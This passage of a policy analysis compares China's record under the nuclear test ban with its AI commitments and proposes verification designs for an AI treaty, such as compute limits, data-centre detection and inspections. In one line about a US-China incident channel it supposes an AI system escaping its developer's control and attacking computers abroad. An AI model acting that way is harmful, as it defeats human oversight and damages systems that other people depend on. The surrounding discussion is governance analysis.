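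Higher-level diplomacy has continued since then. On 12 November the United States said China had agreed that talks between leaders on denuclearisation were important, according to CNA's *US says China agreed importance of leader-level talks to advance denuclearisation* (2026). A week later Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, agreed in Shenzhen to pursue a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026). There is no public sign yet of an agreement on test monitoring or site visits.

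### The experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once settled a similar dispute by measuring each other's explosions. Their 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons but remained unratified for more than a decade. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, partly because some Soviet tests produced very strong seismic signals.

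The difficulty was that rock at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than rock in Nevada. If it behaves like the rock at Lop Nur, a permitted explosion of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.1. The formula for Nevada would convert that magnitude to about 510 kilotons, so a state that kept to the limit could appear to have tested at more than three times the limit.

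In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. They placed a cable in a separate hole near the device. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the visitors calculated the yield from the wave's speed without access to the bomb. The results supported seismologists who had argued that yield estimates should allow for the difference in rock between the two test sites. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force that December.

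Neither country could repeat this today without breaking its own moratorium, but conventional explosives would be enough to imitate an event as small as the one in 2020. China could set off about 10 tons in the northern tunnels at an announced time, with foreign scientists present, while the Makanchi station recorded the signal. If the recording closely matched the one from June 2020, the earlier event was probably an explosion near the same place. A clear mismatch would count against the American account, though an explosion elsewhere on the site would still be possible. Neither result would show whether a 2020 explosion was nuclear.

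The experiment would reveal few of China's weapon secrets, because it needs no nuclear device. A muffled explosion could also show how well chambers in the rock at Lop Nur hide a test, which would help others detect future tests but also help China conceal them. Political conditions are worse than in 1988, when Washington and Moscow both wanted to bring their treaty into force. Today the American government calls the test ban unverifiable, and China denies that there was any test to investigate.

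## China's AI commitments compared with its test ban signature

Since 2023, China has endorsed several international texts on artificial intelligence (AI). Most are declarations of principle without legal force. The exception is an agreement to set up an AI organisation in Shanghai, a treaty that China ratified within four months of signing. Unlike the CTBT, none of these texts combines a definite ban with outside monitoring.

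### The summit declarations

China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The signatories accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them. They resolved to identify shared risks and develop policies against them, but each country may choose its own. The declaration does not ban any kind of model, training or use.

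At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a ministerial statement went a little further, with signatories agreeing to work on thresholds above which an advanced model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. China took part in the summit but did not sign. It is unclear whether the thresholds were the reason, since the statement was no more binding than the one China had signed six months earlier.

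At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement lists safety among many aims, including wider access, transparency and lower energy use. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security. A year later in Delhi, China, the United States and Britain all endorsed the final declaration, which relies on voluntary cooperation.

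The texts China signed in Paris and Delhi contain hardly any limits, so its signatures are weak evidence of its willingness to accept them. The Bletchley Declaration is more useful because China agreed in it to a description of the danger, which would make it awkward for Chinese negotiators to argue later that catastrophic risk from AI is an American invention.

### Military AI and nuclear decisions

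China has been more selective about military AI. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a series of summits on the subject. China endorsed the first outcome document but none of the later ones.

| Document | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US-led Political Declaration on military AI | 2023 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
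| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

All four documents are voluntary, so legal obligation cannot explain why China turned down the last three. Those three are more specific than the first about what armed forces should do, such as testing systems and keeping people responsible for decisions. The United States or its allies also wrote all three. China may have disliked the content, the sponsors or both, and its public remarks don't make clear which.

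Two months after declining the Seoul blueprint, China agreed directly with the United States on a narrower principle. President Xi and President Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not sign a joint document, but each government included the statement in its own account of the meeting.

The Lima wording is the closest China has come to accepting a definite prohibition on a use of AI. If people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a state may not hand that decision to a machine. But the wording covers only the decision itself. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Under the Lima wording, a Chinese AI system could still judge whether a missile attack was under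 way and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order.

Nobody outside China could check even the narrow promise. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground within their borders, but a change to command system software leaves no trace abroad. China probably gave up nothing it wanted, because its leaders have always kept tight personal control over nuclear weapons. That makes the promise believable, but it is poor evidence that China would accept a limit on something it does want.

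### The organisation in Shanghai

China's proposals show which kinds of AI governance it prefers. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of the points concern innovation, infrastructure, standards and help for developing countries. One, on safety, is that governments should assess risks, build testing systems and share information about threats. China wrote the plan alone, as a list of recommendations to everyone, so China can't meaningfully break it.

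At the same conference China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also names Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The United States is not a member. By November WAICO had 38 founding members.

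The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. The organisation's aims include safe and ethical AI, but the official summaries mention no prohibited acts, inspections or duty to report on AI models.

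On 6 November 2026 the NPC's Standing Committee, which acts for China's parliament between its annual sessions, ratified the agreement in a one-sentence decision. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the committee made the decision at a closing meeting where it also adopted a law on cross-border corruption, a law on Antarctica and a revised water law. China ratified the agreement 113 days after signing it, but still has not ratified the CTBT, which it signed more than thirty years ago.

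Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China had shown its "firm commitment" to setting up the organisation by being the first to ratify, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. He described the organisation's focus as practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

The NPC's quick vote on WAICO shows that a treaty can pass quickly when the leadership wants it to, so slow procedure does not excuse the delay over the test ban. Xi had personally announced WAICO, which gave its treaty a powerful supporter that the CTBT may have lacked. But the quick vote is much weaker evidence that China is ready to accept limits, because China proposed WAICO, will host it and appears to give up nothing by joining. The test ban would permanently forbid nuclear tests, which China's weapon designers may still want to conduct.

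China has not joined the main binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists signatures by Canada, Israel, Japan and others, and ratification by the European Union on 15 May 2026, but has no entry for China. China cannot sign before the convention enters into force, because until then only Council of Europe members, the European Union and the other states that helped to negotiate it can do so, and China did not take part in the negotiations.

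### What Xi and Trump agreed in 2026

Two summits in 2026 put AI on the agenda between China and the United States. During President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the two leaders agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a page from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing. Early judgements differed. Fudan CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at a Shanghai university, thought the meeting had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework". *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from DigiChina, a Stanford forum of specialists, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

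Xi's visit to Washington in September produced slightly more concrete commitments. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

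The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Three days later, a Chinese spokesperson still referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (Peng, 2026), a report in the state magazine Beijing Review. The difference is trivial, but it shows how loosely the two sides had settled the details.

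Neither summit limited what either country may build. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments" from the September meeting. Trump said he would leave advanced AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control". These statements suggest that China was not alone in holding back from a stronger agreement.

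The incident channel could still become the most useful of China's AI commitments. If an AI system escaped its developer's control in one country and attacked computers in the other, both governments would want to know quickly that the attack was an accident. For the channel to work, China would have to tell a foreign government something about events inside China. The published results do not specify which incidents count, how soon a government must report them or whether it must report them at all.

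### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

China does not appear to have responded publicly. In its most recent exchange with Britain about AI, on 4 November, a Chinese spokeswoman, Mao Ning, rejected a British warning that China would routinely use AI for hacking by 2028. Mao accused Britain of using the charge as a pretext to curb China's AI development, and said that AI-related cyber risks needed new rules made at the UN, according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026). China has also called the American charge about Lop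 Nur a pretext.

China regularly states a preference for the UN. When reporters asked Guo in September about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI development, he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the UN should be the main channel. China has not followed this position strictly, since it founded WAICO as a separate organisation, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

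The United States is building a rival group, the AI Opportunity Partnership. In August China criticised a reported American plan to tell members they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives". Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that every country may choose its own partners. The CTBT, by contrast, brought the rivals into one organisation, with monitoring stations in China, Russia and the United States.

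China could easily accept the general principle in Britain's proposal, because Xi has already endorsed human control of AI. Independent checks would be much harder for China to accept. If it did accept them, the compact would be closer to the CTBT than any AI text China has endorsed so far.

### Five questions

The table compares China's AI commitments with the test ban. It treats a text as binding only if it creates duties in international law. "None stated" means that official accounts of the agreement mention no such provision.

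| Commitment | Legally binding? | Forbids a definite act? | Condition for entry into force? | Outside monitoring? | Must China hand over data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTBT (signed 1996) | Partly: a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose | Yes, any nuclear explosion, but the full ban is not yet in force | Yes, 44 named states must ratify | Yes, by the CTBTO's network | Not yet, unless a station's contract requires it |
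| REAIM Call to Action (2023) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lima statement with Biden (2024) | No | Nearly: no machine may decide to use nuclear weapons | No | No | No |
| Paris statement (2025) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | No | No | No | No | No, though it favours sharing information on threats |
| Delhi declaration (2026) | No | No | No | No | No |
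| WAICO agreement (ratified 2026) | Yes, once in force | None stated | Yes, ratification, but official accounts give no number | None stated | None stated |
| Incident channel with the United States (2026) | No sign that it is | No | None stated | None stated | Possibly, by reporting incidents |

No AI text comes close to matching the CTBT on more than one or two of these points. The Lima statement has the beginnings of a prohibition but no means of enforcing or checking it. WAICO has a treaty and will have a permanent staff, but it appears to have no power to examine what its members do. The incident channel might provide some information from China, but China would decide what to report. Together, the three still would not amount to monitoring, because no outside body would receive its own readings.

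The "No" answers on entry into force do not make the declarations stronger than the test ban. A text needs an entry-into-force condition only if it creates legal duties that start on a set date. The declarations create almost no such duties, so they could take effect at once. The CTBT's strict condition reflects how much states gave up by joining and how little they trusted each other to do the same.

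The CTBTO built a monitoring system and received Chinese data even though the treaty has not entered into force. Governments could similarly exchange information about AI, such as safety test results or incident reports, before they agree on any limits. China's AI commitments have not yet produced a flow of information comparable to the readings from its monitoring stations.

China's record on AI therefore does not show whether it would accept a binding limit, because nobody has offered it a treaty that would restrict its AI programme and open it to outside checks. It has signed some undemanding texts and declined others, so its signature on the Bletchley Declaration carries slightly more weight than it would if China signed every such text.

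### Company pledges and Chinese law

Chinese companies have also made promises, some more specific than their government's. In May 2024 Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, joined 15 other companies from several countries in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. No AI text endorsed by the Chinese state contains such a conditional ban. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether it has crossed them.

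In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of safety commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. Their promises included dedicated safety teams and testing before release. The alliance's role suggests that officials approved of the pledges, but it does not make them promises by China. If Zhipu dropped its thresholds, China would not have broken a promise, so other governments would have no formal grounds for complaint.

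Company pledges are most useful as evidence of which rules would be technically and commercially tolerable. A government is more likely to accept an international rule if its leading developers already claim to follow something like it. The pledges provide little evidence about whether the state would let foreigners verify compliance, and they don't cover the armed forces.

Domestic law binds these companies much more firmly. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers that offer services to the public in China to keep prohibited content out of their output. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. During an inspection, providers must explain to the authorities the source and size of their training data and how their algorithms work. The rules do not cover systems that a company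 or institute develops without offering them to the Chinese public, which is a large gap if developing very capable models is itself dangerous.

Some official documents on AI safety are only advisory. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities released on 14 September 2026, classifies risks and recommends measures against them. A company that ignored a recommendation would break the law only if a separate rule required the same measure.

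The interim rules do better than any of China's international AI commitments on the same five questions. They are binding and in force, they forbid definite acts, the authorities can inspect, and companies must hand over information. China therefore has the legal means to supervise its AI developers. An international agreement would need such powers, because private companies build many of the most capable models, whereas only states have tested nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would oblige each government to control people and companies on its territory, much as the CTBT obliges governments to prevent nuclear explosions by others.

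But China's ability to inspect its own companies doesn't show that it would let others inspect them. Chinese regulators answer to the same leadership that would have to keep the treaty, and many of the rules they enforce concern political content, which no foreign partner would ask them to regulate. China can also relax its rules whenever it likes, for example if it fears falling behind the United States. Like the test moratorium, a domestic AI rule can be strict and sincerely meant but still last only as long as the government finds it useful.

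## What the test ban record predicts about an AI agreement

China has made no AI commitment that combines a definite limit with outside checks, so its record under the test ban is the best evidence of how it would behave under such a commitment. That record suggests six predictions about a treaty that would limit AI training (the computing process that produces a model) and let outsiders monitor it. The table pairs each prediction with an event that would refute it.

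| Prediction | What would refute it | Support in the nuclear record |
|---|---|---|
| China signs within months if most major countries can join | China stays out for more than a year | Moderate |
| China does not ratify before the United States | China ratifies while the United States has not | Strong |
| China accepts monitoring equipment but controls when data flow | China refuses the equipment, or lets data flow from the start without a long break | Strong for equipment far from secret sites, weak for equipment inside them |
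| China avoids breaches that others would plainly detect | Other governments prove a large breach | Strong, but it reveals little about China's intentions |
| Disputes concern activity too small to monitor well | The first serious dispute concerns something that monitors recorded clearly | Moderate |
| China uses the negotiations to finish what the agreement will ban | China slows its largest training runs while talks continue | Moderate |

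China signed the test ban on the day it opened for signature in 1996, but it never signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It also gave up little by signing in 1996, because the treaty's entry-into-force clause postponed the full ban. An AI agreement that took effect quickly would give China more reason to hesitate.

The prediction about ratification rests on a thirty-year record, but the years are not separate pieces of evidence, because a government that has shelved a treaty does not reconsider it every year. China did ratify the agreement on its AI organisation in Shanghai without the United States, but that agreement appears to impose no limits.

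China's record on monitoring equipment is harder to apply to AI. China let the CTBTO put sensors on its territory, but sent no data before 2014 and then let the data stop for more than a year. All of those stations are far from its nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Sensors for an AI agreement would have to sit inside or beside the data centres that matter, so they would be more like the seismic stations that the United States says China refuses to allow near Lop Nur. China might therefore reject the sensors altogether.

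No one has shown that China carried out a large nuclear test after 1996. The prediction that China would avoid detectable violations of an AI agreement should hold whether or not China is honest, because an honest government would not violate the agreement at all.

The dispute over June 2020 concerns a signal near the limit of what the network can record. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether explosions that everybody had detected exceeded 150 kilotons. A treaty with a numerical limit can produce disputes about cases near that limit, however good the monitoring is, and most proposals for limiting AI training use a numerical limit.

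China conducted six of its last seven tests while its diplomats were negotiating the ban, and its chief negotiator later said that the talks had given it time to finish testing. France also tested until January 1996. This pattern, like several of the other predictions, applies to nuclear powers in general. Like China, the United States signed the treaty on the first day, has never ratified it and has acknowledged no nuclear explosion since.

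### How much the test ban asked of China

China's good conduct is useful evidence only if the treaty required something difficult. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warn that high compliance can mislead, because governments choose which treaties to make. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy pieces.

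They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If cheating would bring two periods of retaliation, the countries can sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Even with the threat of permanent retaliation, they cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

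Arms control agreements have ranged from easy to demanding. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, so it was easy to keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its parties cheated. It limited some converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American ones came closer to 36,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The treaties that later cut American and Soviet missiles are harder to classify. They look demanding and survived without strong enforcement, but Downs and colleagues point out that the Soviet system that had built the missiles was disappearing.

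It is unclear how much the test ban required China to give up. That depends on whether China had finished its test programme in 1996, and it may be giving up more by not testing now that its arsenal has expanded. A cap on AI training would probably require a large sacrifice from the first day, because Chinese developers compete by training more capable models and would have to stop. China's restraint under the test ban would then be a poor guide to whether it would comply with a cap.

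Political scientists also disagree about whether treaties change behaviour at all. Their main test case is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), under which members promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Beth Simmons had estimated that accepting it made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997 and found that those that signed had mostly changed their behaviour beforehand. In roughly the four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. After adjusting for traits that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, Von Stein concluded that signing itself had little effect.

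Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Ratification is politically difficult, so the governments that ratify are mainly those that expect to comply. Because they have then risked their reputation, they try harder to comply when they are tempted not to. Simmons and Hopkins put von Stein's estimate at 13 percentage points and argue that most of the difference comes from other statistical choices, especially how to account for time. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to the original one.

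China also changed its behaviour before it signed the test ban, but only eight weeks before. It was still testing in July 1996, so the approaching treaty probably caused the halt or at least fixed its date. Simmons and Hopkins would count such early compliance as an effect of the treaty. But by their reasoning, China's signature is a weaker promise than it looks, because China has never taken on the burdens of ratifying.

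Statistics cannot settle whether nuclear treaties change what countries do. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 quantitative studies of whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, and their results vary. A study of the test ban's effect on China would have only one country and no comparison group.

China's bargaining and its handling of data are therefore better guides to an AI agreement than its apparent compliance, because they show what China did when it had something to lose.

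### How much a secret test would change

If the American accusation about 22 June 2020 is true, it counts against the view that China keeps the agreements it signs. How much it counts depends on how strong the evidence is, as an example with invented numbers can show.

Suppose there are two views of China. On the first, China keeps what it signs, and the probability that it carried out a covert test is 0.05. On the second, China signed only because breaches are hard to prove, and the probability is 0.5. Now suppose that evidence appears which is *L* times as likely if there was a test as if there was none. It multiplies the odds in favour of the second view by:

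(0.5 × *L* + 0.5) / (0.05 × *L* + 0.95)

For evidence twice as likely under a test, this is 1.5 / 1.05, or about 1.4. The table's last column assumes that an observer first thought the two views equally likely.

| Evidence | Odds of the second view multiply by | Probability of the second view |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely under a test | 1.4 | 59% |
| 10 times as likely | 3.8 | 79% |
| 100 times as likely | 8.5 | 89% |
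| A confirmed test | 10 | 91% |

The public seismic evidence probably belongs near the top of the table, because it favours an explosion only slightly. An observer who started at 50 per cent should therefore move to about 60. American officials may have secret intelligence that justifies a larger shift, but people who have not seen it can give it only limited weight.

Proof that China had never tested covertly would divide the odds of the second view by 1.9, lowering its probability from 50 to 34 per cent. This is a smaller change than a confirmed test would cause, because if China signed in bad faith, there is still an even chance that it never tested.

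The results depend on the two starting probabilities. China may believe that the ban permits very small chain reactions, in which case it might test while sincerely thinking it was keeping its word. If this possibility raises the first probability from 0.05 to 0.25, a confirmed test only doubles the odds, and the weak evidence multiplies them by 1.2. A confirmed test would be much more damaging if China had clearly accepted the zero-yield standard beforehand.

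None of these percentages is the probability that China would cheat on an AI agreement. A government might break one treaty and keep another, depending on what it gains and how likely others are to notice, so the shift for AI should be smaller than the table suggests.

### Who uses the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on AI governance that draw on nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general technology rather than a weapon, that private firms lead its development, that software is hard to monitor and that governments disagree about the risks. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison remains useful, partly because it can also show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

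*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the work closest to the test ban. It compares how non-proliferation treaties, American-Soviet arms limits and test bans were monitored. In each group, the strongest system had no known major failures, but weaker predecessors had some. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) original safeguards covered only the sites that states had declared, and missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than those that governments have already managed.

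For test bans, that clean record rests on little evidence. The network detected all six North Korean tests, but North Korea announced them and most were far above the detection limit. Baker also wrote three years before the United States accused China.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and treats the IAEA as a "vital role model". It proposes tracking AI chips, inspecting data centres and checking the identity of customers who rent computing power. This plan depends on AI needing scarce physical inputs, as bombs do. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) also stresses this similarity. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the similarity is unlikely to last, because advanced chips are reportedly being smuggled to China on a large scale and the few firms that now dominate chip production will eventually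 face competitors.

Other writers use the test ban as a warning. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive ban differed only on how many inspections to allow each year. The two sides could not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

Chinese scholars are divided as well. The political scientist Zheng Yongnian compares the US-China talks on AI with the nuclear negotiations of the Cold War and hopes for a different approach, according to Geopolitechs' *Zheng Yongnian*. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University is more open to including AI in arms control. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026) notes that China's November 2025 arms control white paper was the first with a chapter on fields such as outer space,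 cyberspace and AI, and takes this as a sign that China will be more active.

The most specific Chinese position concerns AI in nuclear command systems. The Tsinghua centre CISS calls a complete ban on such use unrealistic and recommends that China and the United States identify "mutually acceptable red lines" instead. CISS also writes that China distrusts American proposals because it sees American technology controls as attempts to contain its AI development and preserve American hegemony.

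This suspicion has a nuclear precedent. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to one work that Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and rivals would see an AI agreement with the same effect as just as unfair.

A freeze on computing power could easily have that effect. The research group Epoch AI estimates that China has about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or roughly 6 per cent. China has accepted a large disadvantage before, when it stopped testing after far fewer tests than the United States. But it finished a test series first, and its negotiators would probably want similar room to catch up on AI.

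### Where AI differs from nuclear testing

Private companies build many of the leading AI models, so a Chinese company could break an AI agreement without the government's knowledge. Beijing could also order a breach itself and then claim that the company had acted alone. Because China can supervise its companies closely, that excuse would be weak for a very large project and more plausible for a small one.

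AI also has commercial value that nuclear tests lack. A better model can bring in revenue and raise productivity across the economy. A government that limits training gives up these benefits every year, which makes cheating more tempting.

AI technology also changes much faster than nuclear weapons technology. A ten-ton nuclear explosion shakes the ground as much today as it did in 1996, so the monitoring network does not become obsolete as weapons improve. AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, so a computing limit that covers every dangerous model today may miss some in a few years.

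Training also sends no signal across borders. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear monitoring relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, but there is no comparable way to detect a harmful AI system in advance. Outsiders can look for the buildings that house the chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how small a data centre must be to blend in, measuring its size in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

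| Size in H100 chips | Power | What outsiders can see | Likely to be found if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site and power supply | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much less likely |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A container 12 metres long with ordinary cooling units | No |

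The figure of 10,000 chips is the closest thing AI has to a detection threshold, and it is less certain than the thresholds for explosions. It comes from a single program that searched satellite images, finding every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missing all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that hides its chips, much as a tester might muffle an explosion, could make even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips worldwide cannot be traced to an owner, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

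Finding a data centre also does not show what its chips are doing, just as recording an explosion does not show that it was nuclear. A data centre usually stays in place for years, so AI inspectors, unlike test ban inspectors, need not rush to collect evidence that decays in weeks. But its operator can quickly delete records of past training.

Finally, China joined a halt in nuclear testing that the other nuclear powers had already begun, and no such halt exists in AI. When China stopped testing in 1996, Russia had not tested for almost six years and the United States for almost four. Under an AI agreement, China would have to stop at the same time as its main rival, and the test ban record contains no example of that.

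China will probably be reluctant to bind itself to an AI agreement before the United States does, as it was with the test ban, because it has more to lose from acting alone on AI than on nuclear testing. The test ban record also suggests that China will avoid detectable breaches, but this prediction is less useful for AI because far fewer breaches would be detectable.

### Lessons for the design of an agreement

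The test ban's entry-into-force clause lets any one of 44 states block the treaty indefinitely. An AI agreement could instead take effect once a few states with most of the world's advanced chips had ratified it, above all the United States and China. These two could ratify on the same day, since China is reluctant to go first. China might still demand a longer list of required states, as it did in Geneva. As a compromise, the agreement could let the states that had ratified waive the requirement for the others after a fixed number of years, which the test ban does not allow.

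The gap in Chinese data in 2018 and 2019 came after the CTBTO had certified the stations but before it had settled the contracts to run them. Under an AI agreement, no site should count as compliant until its operator has signed a contract to send data, and the operator should keep sending data during any later dispute over money. The monitoring body should also publish how often each site's data arrive, which the CTBTO does not appear to do for individual stations.

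The equipment to collect such data is not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking how a country uses large numbers of AI chips. One relies on security features in the chips. Two use separate devices, which would read the traffic between chips or measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance soon, but states could probably evade the technical ones until there is much more research. Both kinds must also check what a country declares and find what it has not declared.

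Nobody can inspect Lop Nur under the test ban because the treaty is not in force. An AI agreement should therefore allow inspections from the day governments sign it, which they could arrange by applying its inspection rules provisionally. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that giving inspectors physical access to data centres can often replace technical tools that do not yet work.

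China may refuse broad inspections at first, but starting small could still be worthwhile. As Baker notes, all the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's inspections began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. The United States and China could start with one declared data centre each.

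The rules should also include a consequence for refusing access. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council for blocking an investigation, even without proof of a violation. Under the test ban as it stands, the accuser has to rely on data it can gather from outside China, and China loses little by staying silent.

The zero-yield standard prohibits explosions much smaller than the network can reliably identify. Some proposed AI limits have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above a certain total number of calculations. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, the time needed to reach each limit is:

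time in seconds = limit / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

| Limit | With 1,000 chips | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A cheat could break the strictest limit, 10²⁴, within a month in a building that looks like a supermarket. Breaking the loosest, 10²⁷, within a year would take about 80,000 chips, which are much harder to hide. On these figures, outsiders could monitor the loosest limit fairly well, but not the strictest. Even the loosest limit could become harder to monitor if developers learn to train efficiently across several small sites.

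A higher limit would also permit some models that the stricter proposals would ban as too dangerous. Two tiers would reduce this problem. Three of the four proposals already combine a ban on the largest training runs with licensing or monitoring of smaller ones. The lower tier would be easy to evade, but a government caught hiding a smaller run would have broken a duty to report rather than the ban itself. Unlike the test ban's fixed limit of zero, both limits would need regular review, because better methods will reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires.
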